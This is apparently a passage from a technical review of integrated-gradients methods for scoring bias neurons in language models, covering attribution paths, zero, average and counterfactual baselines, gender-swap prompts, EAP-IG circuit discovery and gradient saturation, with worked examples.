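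The curve affects the ranking. In the earlier example, $G = \min(1, a+b) + 0.2c$, the neurons might follow $a = t$, $c = t$ and $b = t^2$ as the input moves from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. All three still go from 0 to 1, but $b$ rises more slowly at first. The sum $a + b$ reaches 1 at $t \approx 0.62$, when $a$ is 0.62 and $b$ is 0.38, and these values are their scores. Neurons $a$ and $b$ have the same activation and the same role in $G$, so $a$ ranks higher only because it responds sooner to the blended input.

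An activation may also rise and fall again along the way. Take $F = de$, with $e = t$ and $d = 4t(1 - t)$. Neuron $d$ is zero at both ends of the path, so ablating it on the actual input changes nothing. Its conductance is nevertheless

$$\int_0^1 t\,(4 - 8t)\, dt = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

and $e$ gets $+\tfrac{2}{3}$, although $F$ is zero at both ends. For a language model, this could happen if a blend of the embeddings of "nurse" and "man" activates a neuron that neither word activates. Such a neuron could rank high without playing any part in how the model processes either real prompt.

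Dhamdhere and colleagues provide some evidence that conductance picks out useful units. They used each score to choose a few filters from an image classifier, then trained new classifiers on those filters alone, in four tasks with five image classes each. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation and 48.5% for an earlier score called internal influence. Internal influence averages the gradient along the same input path as conductance but leaves out the distance the activation moves, so the 20-point gap between the two comes from that distance and not from the path.

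Dhamdhere and colleagues also prove that the conductances of a layer's neurons add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if the input can affect the output only through that layer. A transformer's feed-forward layer does not meet this condition, because it adds its output to a running vector that also carries information past the layer. The conductances of its neurons therefore add up to only the part of the difference that passes through them.

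Even in a network without such a bypass, completeness is of little use for judging a short list of neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the scores add up to the effect of resetting all the neurons in a layer, but that this equality does not hold for a subset.

*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses the input path on transformers too. It applies Shrikumar and colleagues' version to cross-encoders, which read a search query and a document together and score how well they match.

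### The two versions of EAP-IG

In circuit discovery, researchers use two different paths under one name. They usually work with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as units, and with the connections between units, called edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A method called edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge from a single gradient. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced that gradient with an average over an input path and named the result EAP-IG. For an edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the score is

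$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{n}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial z_v}$$

In this formula, which is the "inputs" version, $z$ and $z'$ are the word embeddings of the original and the counterfactual prompt, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on those prompts, and the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. $L$ is the target with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the edge raises the target.

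EAP-IG resembles conductance, but conductance multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves at that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total distance. The two agree if the activation moves at a constant rate. In the example where $b$ lags behind $a$, EAP-IG scores both neurons 0.62 because they have the same average gradient and cover the same distance. With 0.2 for $c$, the scores add up to 1.44, although $G$ changes by only 1.2. EAP-IG therefore lacks completeness, but it is less sensitive to when a neuron responds. It also gives zero to any neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts.

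The "activations" version comes from work by Marks and colleagues on circuits of learned features. It keeps the original prompt $s$ and overrides the unit's output:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\bigl(s \mid z_u \leftarrow z'_u + \tfrac{k}{n}(z_u - z'_u)\bigr)}{\partial z_v}$$

The arrow means that the program sets $u$ to this value whatever the model would have calculated.

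Interpolating activations takes more computation than interpolating the input. With an interpolated input, one backward pass gives the gradients for every layer, so $n$ steps take $n$ passes. Overriding units in several layers during the same run makes the scores wrong, because changing an early unit alters the inputs of later ones. Marks and colleagues therefore interpolate one group of parallel units at a time, with $n$ passes for each group. With five steps, the 12 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small take at least 120 passes, compared with 5 for interpolating the input.

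Hanna and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each version to select circuits, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt, and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. The two versions did about equally well. A much simpler score, which averages only the gradients at the two ends of the path, did worse than the inputs version on just one task, subject–verb agreement. The exact path seems to matter little for finding circuits of heads and blocks in a small model. But the test measures whole circuits, so two methods could score equally well while ranking individual units differently.

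One of the six tasks concerns gender bias. The model reads prompts such as "The nurse said that", and the target is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", or the reverse for occupations with a male stereotype. The counterfactual prompt replaces the occupation with "man" or "woman". EAP and EAP-IG both found circuits that preserved more than 80% of the behaviour, though their circuits of up to 500 edges did worse than those chosen by actual patching. Averaging helped more clearly on other tasks, such as naming the broader category a word belongs to.

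*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) applied the inputs version with five steps to gendered predictions in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype ("The nurse identifies as") fully reproduced the model's behaviour when a pronoun gives the gender ("She identifies as"). The input path therefore did not separate stereotypes from ordinary knowledge of gender. Both results concern circuits, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings of bias neurons.

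### What the IG² formula leaves to the code

In the IG² formula, only one neuron's value changes. Taken literally, this is a single-neuron path, and the score is a zero-ablation effect.

Scaling each neuron separately would be very slow. With 20 steps for each neuron in BERT-base, it takes 737,280 passes per prompt, 20 times as many as ablating each neuron once. Scaling all the activations of a layer together takes 3,072 times fewer passes, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons in the layer.

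| Path | Passes per prompt in BERT-base, 20 steps | Sum of the scores in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 737,280 | No fixed total |
| Layer | 240 | Effect of ablating the whole layer |
| Input (conductance) | 20 | Part of the output difference that passes through the layer |

This gives programmers a strong reason to use the layer path, and the result would still look like the published formula, an activation multiplied by an average of 20 gradients. Because the formula doesn't specify which path to use, two programs described as computing IG² could rank $a$, $b$ and $c$ in opposite orders.

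There are two precedents in circuit discovery. The formula for the activations version of EAP-IG is written for a single unit, but $n$ passes per group are enough only if all the units in the group move together. Another variant moves the units of all layers at once. Hanna and colleagues found it in the code of AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding program by Miller and colleagues, who had not described it directly. On GPT-2 small, this variant did worse than the inputs version on five of the six tasks.

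Two checks on one layer can show which path a program uses. If each score matches the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, the program moves one neuron at a time. If the scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, it moves all the layer's neurons together. The checks should use a layer and a target for which the individual effects do not add up to the whole-layer effect. In the last layer before the logits, with a logit gap as the target, both checks would succeed because the neurons do not interact there.

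A paper's wording does not always make clear which path it uses. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons involved in judging whether statements are true, describes a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input. It then explains the score as the effect of gradually shifting the neuron's activation from its baseline value to its actual value. These paths differ unless the activation changes in proportion to the input.

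The name Neuron Integrated Gradients can also cause confusion because it refers to two different methods. Shrikumar and colleagues use it for their version of conductance. In *Neuron Attribution*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Captum, it refers to a method that treats the neuron's activation as the output and attributes it to the inputs. Captum's method can help explain what activates a neuron, but it does not measure how much the neuron contributes to a demographic gap.

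### Why a straight line?

The original argument for the straight line used a theorem from cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide a joint bill. According to the theorem, any rule that satisfies three axioms is an average over monotone paths, along which no user's demand decreases. The axioms are completeness, linearity, and a zero share for any user whose demand never affects the bill. The theorem also assumes that more demand never lowers the bill and that nobody pays a negative share.

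Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, since raising an activation can lower the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that the claim is false for them, using a path that moves backwards for part of the way. Scores from this path satisfy the axioms but can be negative for a function that never decreases, which is impossible for an average over monotone paths. The paper repairs the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline to their actual values.

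This still allows many monotone paths. Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to single out the straight line, but symmetry constrains the path only when two features share both their baseline and their actual value. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses this gap to construct paths that are straight in such cases and curved in others. The paper does not recommend these paths, and says that giving up straight lines would need a justification.

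Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with an axiom about units of measurement. Converting a temperature feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, should not change any score. Every path must then be a stretched copy of the same basic path, and adding symmetry leaves the straight line as the only possible monotone path. The axiom makes sense for neurons too, because doubling a neuron's activation and halving the row of weights it multiplies would leave the model's output unchanged.

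These results apply to the layer path, where the neurons are the inputs to the rest of the network. They rule out moving $a$ before $b$, because $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable and must get equal scores. Single-neuron scores also treat $a$ and $b$ equally, but they violate completeness, since 0, 0 and 0.2 do not add up to 1.2. Completeness is a natural requirement for dividing a total among neurons, but a researcher who wants to know what happens when one neuron is removed does not need it.

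The axioms give less support to input paths. A straight line between two inputs usually becomes a curve in the activations, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes that this curve may not be monotone. Scores computed along such a curve can violate non-decreasing positivity. In the earlier example, neuron $d$ gets a score of $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ even though $F$ stays at zero when $d$ and $e$ move straight from their baselines to their actual values. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uniqueness result for conductance and defend the method as a natural use of the chain rule.

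The axioms also do not cover comparisons between layers. On a layer path, the scores in each layer add up to the effect of ablating that whole layer, so a ranking of all the neurons in a model mixes shares of different totals. A neuron could rank high because ablating its layer has a large effect, or because few other neurons in the layer contribute to that effect. Single-neuron scores do not have this problem, since each is the effect of one ablation on the same output.

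### Curved paths and fixed orders

For input features, several methods replace the straight line. A guided path adapts to the gradients along the way to avoid regions where they are noisy. A blur path starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Other paths use a generative model, and for text a path could pass through the embeddings of real words instead of blends. *IG2* (2024) builds its path step by step from gradients. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the integrated gap gradients of Liu and colleagues.

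No published study appears to score bias neurons with a guided, discretized or sequential path. Any of these paths could change the scores when a whole layer is interpolated, but none would when only a single neuron is. Completeness would still hold, as it does for a path of any shape.

A guided path depends on the target, so the path for P(female) would generally differ from the path for P(male). Subtracting the two single-word scores would then no longer give the signed score for the demographic gap. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the path for the gap and using it for both words.

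Blurring has no obvious counterpart for neurons, because it relies on pixels having neighbours and the neurons of a layer have no meaningful order. A discretized path is easier to adapt. A researcher could record a layer's activations on a series of real prompts instead of scaling them, for example with "man", "person", "assistant" and "nurse" in the same sentence, then multiply the gradient at each stage by the change in activation and add up the products. Every point on the path would be a state that the model reaches on real text. With only a few prompts, however, the steps would be large, and the sum could be far from the true output difference.

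A sequential path moves the neurons one after another. The neuron that moves last gets its single-neuron score, because all the others have already reached their actual values. The score of the neuron that moves first is the effect of moving it while all the others are at their baselines. In the three-neuron example, $a$ scores 0 if it moves last and 1 if it moves first, so the order determines whether it ranks last or first.

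Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint payoff. It gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each, the same as the straight line, but the two methods can differ widely. In an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, $x_1^{100}\, x_2$ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2, the Shapley value divides the output equally, while the straight line gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it. Even one random order takes 3,072 runs for a layer of BERT-base, as many as ablating each neuron once, and a reliable average would take many orders.

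## The baseline: zero, average or counterfactual demographic activation

A neuron's score depends on the baseline as well as the target and the path. A zero baseline shows what would change if the neuron were inactive, and an average baseline shows what would change if it had its usual activation. A counterfactual baseline uses the neuron's activation on a matched prompt about another group, so the score shows what would change if the neuron responded as it does for that group. The same neuron can rank first with one baseline and last with another.

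Most published scores for bias neurons use a zero baseline. Gamboa and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both follow Liu and colleagues in using it. Veloso and Schütze use a counterfactual baseline to score the connections in their circuits but a zero baseline to score individual neurons, so the two sets of scores measure different things about gender.

### Two neurons under three baselines

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The nurse said that", and the target is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The counterfactual prompt is "The man said that". Neuron $u$ has an activation of 2.0 on both prompts, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the target. Neuron $v$ has an activation of 0.9 on the "nurse" prompt and 0.1 on the "man" prompt, and each unit adds 0.5. Over a larger set of texts, $u$ averages 1.8 and $v$ averages 0.5.

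Because these effects are linear, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path. The score is the effect per unit, $s$, times the distance from the baseline $m'$ to the actual activation $\bar m$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = s\,(\bar m - m')$$

| Baseline | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.3 × (2.0 − 0) = 0.60 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45 |
| Average | 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.8) = 0.06 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20 |
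| Counterfactual | 0.3 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40 |

Neuron $u$ pushes the model towards "she" on almost any text. A researcher who wants to shrink the gap on the "nurse" prompt by zeroing one neuron should choose $u$. But $u$ has exactly the same effect on the "man" prompt, so it can't account for the difference in the model's output between the two prompts. Part of that difference comes from neuron $v$.

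The zero-baseline score contains the counterfactual score. With $m_{cf}$ for the activation on the counterfactual prompt,

$$s\,\bar m = s\,(\bar m - m_{cf}) + s\,m_{cf}$$

For $v$, this is 0.45 = 0.40 + 0.05, and for $u$ it is 0.60 = 0 + 0.60. The last term is the part of the score that does not come from the swap. On single-neuron paths, a similar split holds even for nonlinear effects, because each score is a difference between two outputs. Reporting both parts would show whether a neuron's rank comes from the word "nurse" or from a general preference for "she".

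The average baseline depends heavily on the texts used to compute it. A researcher would get the value of 0.5 for $v$ by averaging over equal numbers of "nurse" and "man" prompts. In ordinary text, where few sentences mention nurses, the average might be closer to 0.1 and the score closer to 0.40.

An average baseline can also fail if the researcher computes it over the same prompts being scored. Differences from an average add up to zero, so if a neuron has the same linear effect on every prompt, its scores add up to zero too, however strongly it responds to gender. The researcher should therefore compute the average from other text or score only one side of each pair.

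### Neurons that matter by staying silent

A third neuron, $w$, is inactive on the "nurse" prompt and has an activation of 1.0 on the "man" prompt, where each unit of activation lowers the gap by 0.3. Its inactivity is one reason the model prefers "she" after "nurse". The zero baseline gives it a score of 0 because its activation stays at 0 along the whole path. The counterfactual baseline gives it −0.3 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.30, which ranks it well above $u$.

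*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a study of neurons that express facts in several languages, rejects the zero baseline on the related ground that a neuron with zero activation can still carry information. It takes its baseline values from other sentences instead.

This problem is familiar from images, where a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes pressure recordings of the oesophagus in which low values are the sign of disease. A baseline of zero removes attribution from these low values, which are where a doctor would look for it.

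*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) drew attention to the problem with interactive pictures of how the baseline changes a heatmap. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which cites it, lists several candidate baselines for scoring hidden layers of image networks, including the activations that a noisy or average image produces and a set of activations close to the actual ones that makes the network as uncertain as possible. For text, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) ran integrated gradients with both a zero vector and a mask token, the placeholder that BERT-type models use for a missing word.

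For bias, the counterpart of the uncertainty-seeking baseline is the nearest set of activations at which the model gives both groups the same probability. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a neutral output alone does not make a good baseline. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and if that picture is the baseline, the attributions may reflect the artificial change. A baseline optimised for equal probabilities could have the same problem.

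Counterfactual baselines can also miss a neuron's effect, since they give $u$ a score of zero however large its effect is. *LIG* (2026), a method for tracing information flow within transformer layers, has the same problem when it uses a token's own representation as the reference. The token's contribution to itself is then zero by construction, so the method estimates it by rescaling the value from a zero baseline. For bias neurons, a score of zero from a counterfactual baseline means only that the activation did not change or that changing it had no effect.

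### Building the counterfactual prompt

A counterfactual baseline is easiest to construct when the prompt names the group. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) uses openings such as "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". Replacing "man" with "woman" gives the counterfactual prompt, and each neuron's activation on one prompt can serve as its baseline for the other.

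When the demographic word is the answer, as in "The Gender of this lonely person is", the prompt contains no group to swap, so the researcher must swap the stereotype cue instead, for example "lonely" for "ambitious". The sentence pairs of Gamboa and colleagues can't supply this baseline, because the two sentences in a pair become the same prompt once the first word is blank, and every neuron would score zero. For the pair about women and men being "too sensitive", a usable counterfactual would have to change "sensitive".

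Apart from the stereotype, the replacement should differ from the original as little as possible. This is hard even with short prompts. "Lonely" and "ambitious" differ in tone as well as in their association with gender, and "nurse" and "engineer" also differ in workplace. Martra and colleagues contrast a "heavy" patient with a "light" one in one pair, but few people would call a patient "light", so some neurons may respond to the odd wording. In Spanish, Martra and colleagues swap whole noun phrases, such as "el médico" for "la médica", because changing only the noun would break grammatical agreement.

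Both prompts should also split into the same number of tokens. If "kindergarten teacher" becomes "man", the later words shift to earlier positions, and a neuron at one word would get its baseline from a different word. Martra and colleagues checked the 14 attribute pairs in their English dataset with the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B. When they moved to another model, Salamandra-2B, they had to skip pairs that no longer matched, which left far fewer in some categories. If "man" or "woman" doesn't have the right number of tokens, Veloso and Schütze choose another gendered noun. These rules affect which groups and occupations enter a ranking. The constraint is looser when only the last position is scored, because the last positions of the two prompts correspond even if their lengths differ.

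Names are easy to swap, but they can indicate age, ethnicity and class as well as gender. Replacing "Emily" with "Jamal" changes the likely ethnicity along with the gender, and replacing "Judy" with "Ryan" may suggest a younger person. Veloso and Schütze treat names as indicators of gender and acknowledge that this can be inaccurate. In their tests, circuits found using prompts with names worked worst on other gender tasks, perhaps because the model processes names differently from words like "woman". Averaging over many names helps only if the male and female lists are balanced for age, ethnicity and class.

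### The gender swap of Vig and colleagues

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured neuron effects with a counterfactual swap and no gradients. Mediation analysis comes from medical statistics. For example, a drug may cause headaches, patients may take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may affect their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's effect through the aspirin from its other effects on recovery. Vig and colleagues treat the wording of the prompt as the drug and a neuron as the aspirin.

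They first run GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" by that of "she". In their example, this is 3.1% over 22.4%, or about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", it is 31.5% over 2.4%, or about 13.1. They then patch one neuron's activation from the "man" prompt into the run on the "nurse" prompt. If $y$ is the original ratio and $y_{patched}$ the new one, the neuron's indirect effect is

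$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{y_{patched}}{y} - 1$$

On a single-neuron path with a counterfactual baseline, the integrated-gradients score for the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" equals $\log(1 + \mathrm{NIE})$. The integrated-gradients score and the NIE therefore rank neurons identically on a single prompt.

When effects are averaged over prompts, the ranking of two neurons can depend on whether the scale is logarithmic. If one neuron has an indirect effect of 10 on one prompt and none on nine others, its average is 1.0. Another neuron with an effect of 0.5 on all ten prompts averages only 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.41. Vig and colleagues averaged ratios over 2,873 prompts, which combine 17 templates with 169 occupations, so a small number of prompts could strongly affect their ranking.

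Vig and colleagues found the largest effects in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Gamboa and colleagues, who used a zero baseline, found bias neurons mainly in the deepest layers. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this contrast to the baseline. Vig and colleagues patched coordinates of the running vector at the occupation word, whereas Gamboa and colleagues scored feed-forward neurons in much newer models. At the embedding layer, patching a coordinate also partly replaces the word "nurse" with "man", so a large effect there is not surprising.

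### Which way to swap, and what counts as neutral

Vig and colleagues change "nurse" to "man" but "doctor" to "woman". They always put the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun in the numerator of the ratio, so a positive effect means a move away from the stereotype. Without such a rule, the scores from opposite swaps can cancel. Neuron $v$ scores 0.40 when "man" provides the baseline for "nurse" and −0.40 when "nurse" provides the baseline for "man", so its average is zero. In a real model, the two scores may not be exact opposites, because the rest of the prompt can change how strongly the neuron affects the output.

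Martra and colleagues avoid the cancellation by dropping the sign. For a set $P$ of prompt pairs, their score for a neuron is

$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \mu\bigl(a_p^{(1)}\bigr) - \mu\bigl(a_p^{(2)}\bigr) \right|$$

where $a_p^{(1)}$ and $a_p^{(2)}$ are its activations on the two prompts and $\mu$ averages over token positions. This is the distance part of integrated gradients without the gradient. If the activations in the example are such averages, $v$ scores 0.8 and $w$ scores 1.0, although a higher activation of $v$ widens the gap and a higher activation of $w$ narrows it. Martra and colleagues found that zeroing their top neurons could move bias in either direction, and they blame the missing sign. A neuron with a large activation difference may also have no effect on the answer at all.

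Another drawback of replacing "nurse" with "man" is that "man" is not a neutral reference. In Vig and colleagues' example, the value on the logarithmic scale rises from −2.57 for the "man" prompt to 1.98 for the "nurse" prompt, a difference of 4.55. More than half of this difference is the change from a strong preference for "he" to no preference. A counterfactual score would divide that part among neurons too, although it reflects the meaning of "man" and not a stereotype about nurses. A neuron that responds only to "man" could therefore score high without distinguishing nurses from engineers.

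Using "person" avoids this in principle. Vig and colleagues tried it, measuring the probability of "they". *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, reports that with the gendered swap, most of the top neurons in GPT-2 small were in the embeddings and the first hidden layer. With "person", only about 30 of the top 100 were there, and the rest were spread over later layers. This is the closest thing to a comparison of one ranking under two references. But the answer word changed along with the reference, and "they" can also refer to several people, so the shift can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

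A word that sounds neutral may not produce neutral predictions. After "The person said that", the model might well give "he" a higher probability than "she". *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* checks its baselines for search models by calculating how much the output favours "relevant" over "not relevant" across 1,000 examples, and prefers baselines for which this difference is closest to zero. A researcher could check the average demographic gap on "person" prompts in the same way.

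Even supposedly empty tokens can change a model's output. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a test in which a language model's output at a length of 50 tokens was 0.69 for padding, which normally only fills unused space, and 0.08 for mask tokens. At a length of one token, both gave about 1.4. A baseline that is neutral for a long prompt may therefore not be neutral for a short one.

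### Averaging over many references

A researcher can also score a neuron against many reference activations and average the scores. If the neuron's effect is linear, this gives the same result as using the average activation as the baseline. Otherwise the results can differ a lot. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 on half of all texts and 2.0 on the other half, and add 0.4 to the gap only when its activation exceeds 1.5. Its average activation is 1.0, a value it never takes. On a prompt where its activation is 2.0, the average baseline gives it a score of 0.4. Scoring it against real texts gives 0.4 for the texts where its activation is 0 and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.2.

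Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, use several baselines to score neurons that express facts. They replace one word of the prompt at a time, with a mask token in BERT-type models and an end-of-sequence token in GPT-type models, and record the resulting activations as baselines. They then sum the scores over all words and normalise them. For bias, this would mix the effect of replacing "nurse" with that of replacing "said", so replacing only the stereotype cue seems more useful.

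Their formulas are also inconsistent. The integral correctly multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, but the sum that approximates it multiplies by the full activation. With linear effects, anyone who copies the sum will get the zero-baseline score whatever baseline they choose. Neuron $u$ would get 0.60 even if its baseline equaled its actual activation.

### Does the model ever reach these activations?

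Whether zero is a natural value depends partly on the activation function. BERT uses GELU, which multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The result never falls below about −0.17 and is close to zero for any strongly negative $z$, so zero is an ordinary "off" value for a BERT neuron.

Llama models use gated neurons. Each one multiplies two numbers that the layer calculates from the running vector $x$:

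$$m = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{gate}(x)) \times \mathrm{up}(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is also close to zero for strongly negative $z$. The activation is zero if either factor is zero, but it can be large with either sign, so zero is in the middle of the possible range and some neurons may rarely come near it. Sundararajan and colleagues defend zero vectors as a baseline for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That argument does not extend to activations, which the model calculates afresh for each prompt. A better test of the zero baseline is to record a neuron's activations on ordinary text and see how often they are close to zero.

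Even if zero is a normal activation for each neuron, it may be abnormal for every neuron in a layer to be zero at once. When the integration path starts with a whole layer at zero, that layer adds nothing to the residual stream except any constant term. The later layers have probably never received such an input in training, so their gradients at that point may be a poor guide to how the model works on real text.

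A counterfactual layer path starts and ends with activations from real prompts, but its midpoint, halfway between "nurse" and "man", might resemble the model's state on "assistant" or might match no prompt. On an input path, the artificial state is an input, such as the zero embeddings that Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest for text, and it can produce nonzero activations.

Even on a single-neuron path, the starting state may be unusual. Setting $v$ to 0.1 on the "nurse" prompt combines one neuron's response to "man" with every other neuron's response to "nurse", which may be unrealistic even though 0.1 is a realistic value for $v$. Veloso and Schütze raise a similar concern about replacing activations with zero or the mean.

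### Perfect counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues provide a formal argument for counterfactual baselines. Let $x$ be a medical image, $C(x)$ a classifier's output for a disease, and $S$ the smallest set of pixels responsible for the prediction. They call a baseline $CF^*$ a perfect counterfactual if the classifier's prediction for it is neutral, if it equals $x$ at every pixel outside $S$, and if the difference $C(x) - C(CF^*)$ depends only on pixels in $S$. They prove that

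$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; CF^*) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x; CF^*) = C(x) - C(CF^*)$$

Outside $S$, the baseline equals the input, so the score is zero. By completeness, the scores inside $S$ add up to the whole difference in output. This result follows mostly from the definition of a perfect counterfactual, since anyone who has one can find $S$ by comparing the two images.

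The same arithmetic applies to a layer path. Neurons with the same activation on both prompts get zero, and the rest share the effect of replacing the layer's activations. But attention passes information about a swapped word to later positions, so the swap will usually change nearly every activation there at least slightly, and the proposition will exclude hardly any neurons. The proposition also requires a neutral prediction, which "The man said that" clearly does not produce. The neurons whose activations change will include some that respond to hospitals or occupations, and nobody can mark in advance which neurons carry a stereotype in the way that radiologists can mark a tumour on a scan.

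A second result covers imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline $b$,

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; CF^*) \rVert \le \left( \tfrac{L}{2} \lVert x - CF^* \rVert + G \right) \lVert b - CF^* \rVert$$

where the double bars measure length, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $G$ is the largest size of any partial derivative along the path. The closer the baseline is to the perfect counterfactual, the lower the limit on the error. This doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because an error within the limit can still reverse two neurons with similar scores. The proof also assumes a gradient without jumps, which rules out the absolute gap in IG² wherever the two groups are level.

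Geiger and colleagues tested their approach on three kinds of medical data. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each image and calculated how much of the attribution fell outside the diseased region (lower is better).

| Baseline or method | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Average of all healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
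| 50 healthy images, scores averaged | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Matched healthy version | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Difference from the matched version, no gradients | 87% | 97% | 89% |

The matched version did best on two of the three, but a simple blurred image did slightly better on the X-rays, at 87%. Averaging over unmatched images did worse than the zero baseline on brain scans. If neurons behave similarly, a matched prompt should be more useful than an average over many loosely related ones. The last row is also a reason for caution about scores like that of Martra and colleagues, which use the difference in activations without a gradient.

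In another test, Geiger and colleagues added an artificial tumour to healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was an exact counterfactual. The attributions gradually worsened as the baseline moved from the original scan towards zero. These results are encouraging for counterfactual baselines, but the measure scores attributions by how well they match regions that experts have marked, and bias neurons have no equivalent of those regions.

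No known study ranks the same bias neurons under zero, average and counterfactual baselines. The comparison would take little computation. On a layer path, a counterfactual baseline needs one extra forward pass per prompt to record the starting activations, and an average baseline can reuse one set of stored values for all prompts. The target, path and prompts would have to stay fixed so that only the baseline could change the ranking. Neurons like $u$ should fall in the ranking when the baseline changes from zero to counterfactual, and neurons like $w$ should rise. It is not known how many published bias neurons resemble $u$.

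## Saturation and step count: where gradients vanish and sums go wrong

The target, path and baseline determine a neuron's exact score, but programs estimate it from the gradients at a few points on the path. The estimate can be far off if the output changes sharply on one stretch of the path and hardly at all on the rest. Liu and colleagues use 20 points for IG², and where they place them makes the error larger than necessary.

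### Where gradients vanish

A function is saturated where its output barely responds to its input. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities is a familiar case. If a word has probability $P$ and logit $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z} = P(1 - P)$$

The derivative of a word's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999. A neuron that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.999 therefore has almost no gradient at its actual activation, because a slightly higher activation can't add much. For a prompt on which "female" gets 0.30 and "male" 0.18, the derivatives are 0.21 and 0.15, so the final softmax causes little saturation. Saturation is a bigger problem for chat models that are nearly certain of an answer. Scoring the difference between two logits instead of a probability avoids this softmax, but the gradient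 still passes through the nonlinear steps before it.

Normalization layers, which rescale the running vector to a standard size, also saturate. Suppose a neuron contributes $a$ in one direction and everything else contributes 1 in a perpendicular direction. After rescaling, the neuron's contribution is $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$. As $a$ goes from 0 to 10, this rises from 0 to 0.995, but the gradient at 10 is only 0.001. Gradient times activation is therefore 0.01, about a hundredth of the true change.

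In attention, each token position assigns scores to other positions, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output $z$ with respect to the score $u_j$ of position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial u_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

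Here $s_k$ is the weight of position $k$, and $g_k$ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient is close to zero if position $j$ has nearly all the weight, because every other $s_k$ is then tiny. It is also close to zero if the positions that share the weight carry the same information, because a higher score for one only takes weight from others with the same effect.

Scores for bias neurons use the activation after the feed-forward neuron's nonlinear function, such as GELU. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make the same choice in *AtP\** because the output is then closer to a linear function of the activation. The saturation that affects bias neurons therefore comes mostly from later layers.

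### Why a 20-step sum can fall short

Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ rises from 0 to 1 and the probability of a word is

$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(8a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8a}}$$

The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9997, so the true change is 0.500. The gradient is $8P(1-P)$, which is 2 at the baseline but 0.003 at the actual activation. Gradient times activation gives a score of 0.003 and misses nearly the whole effect.

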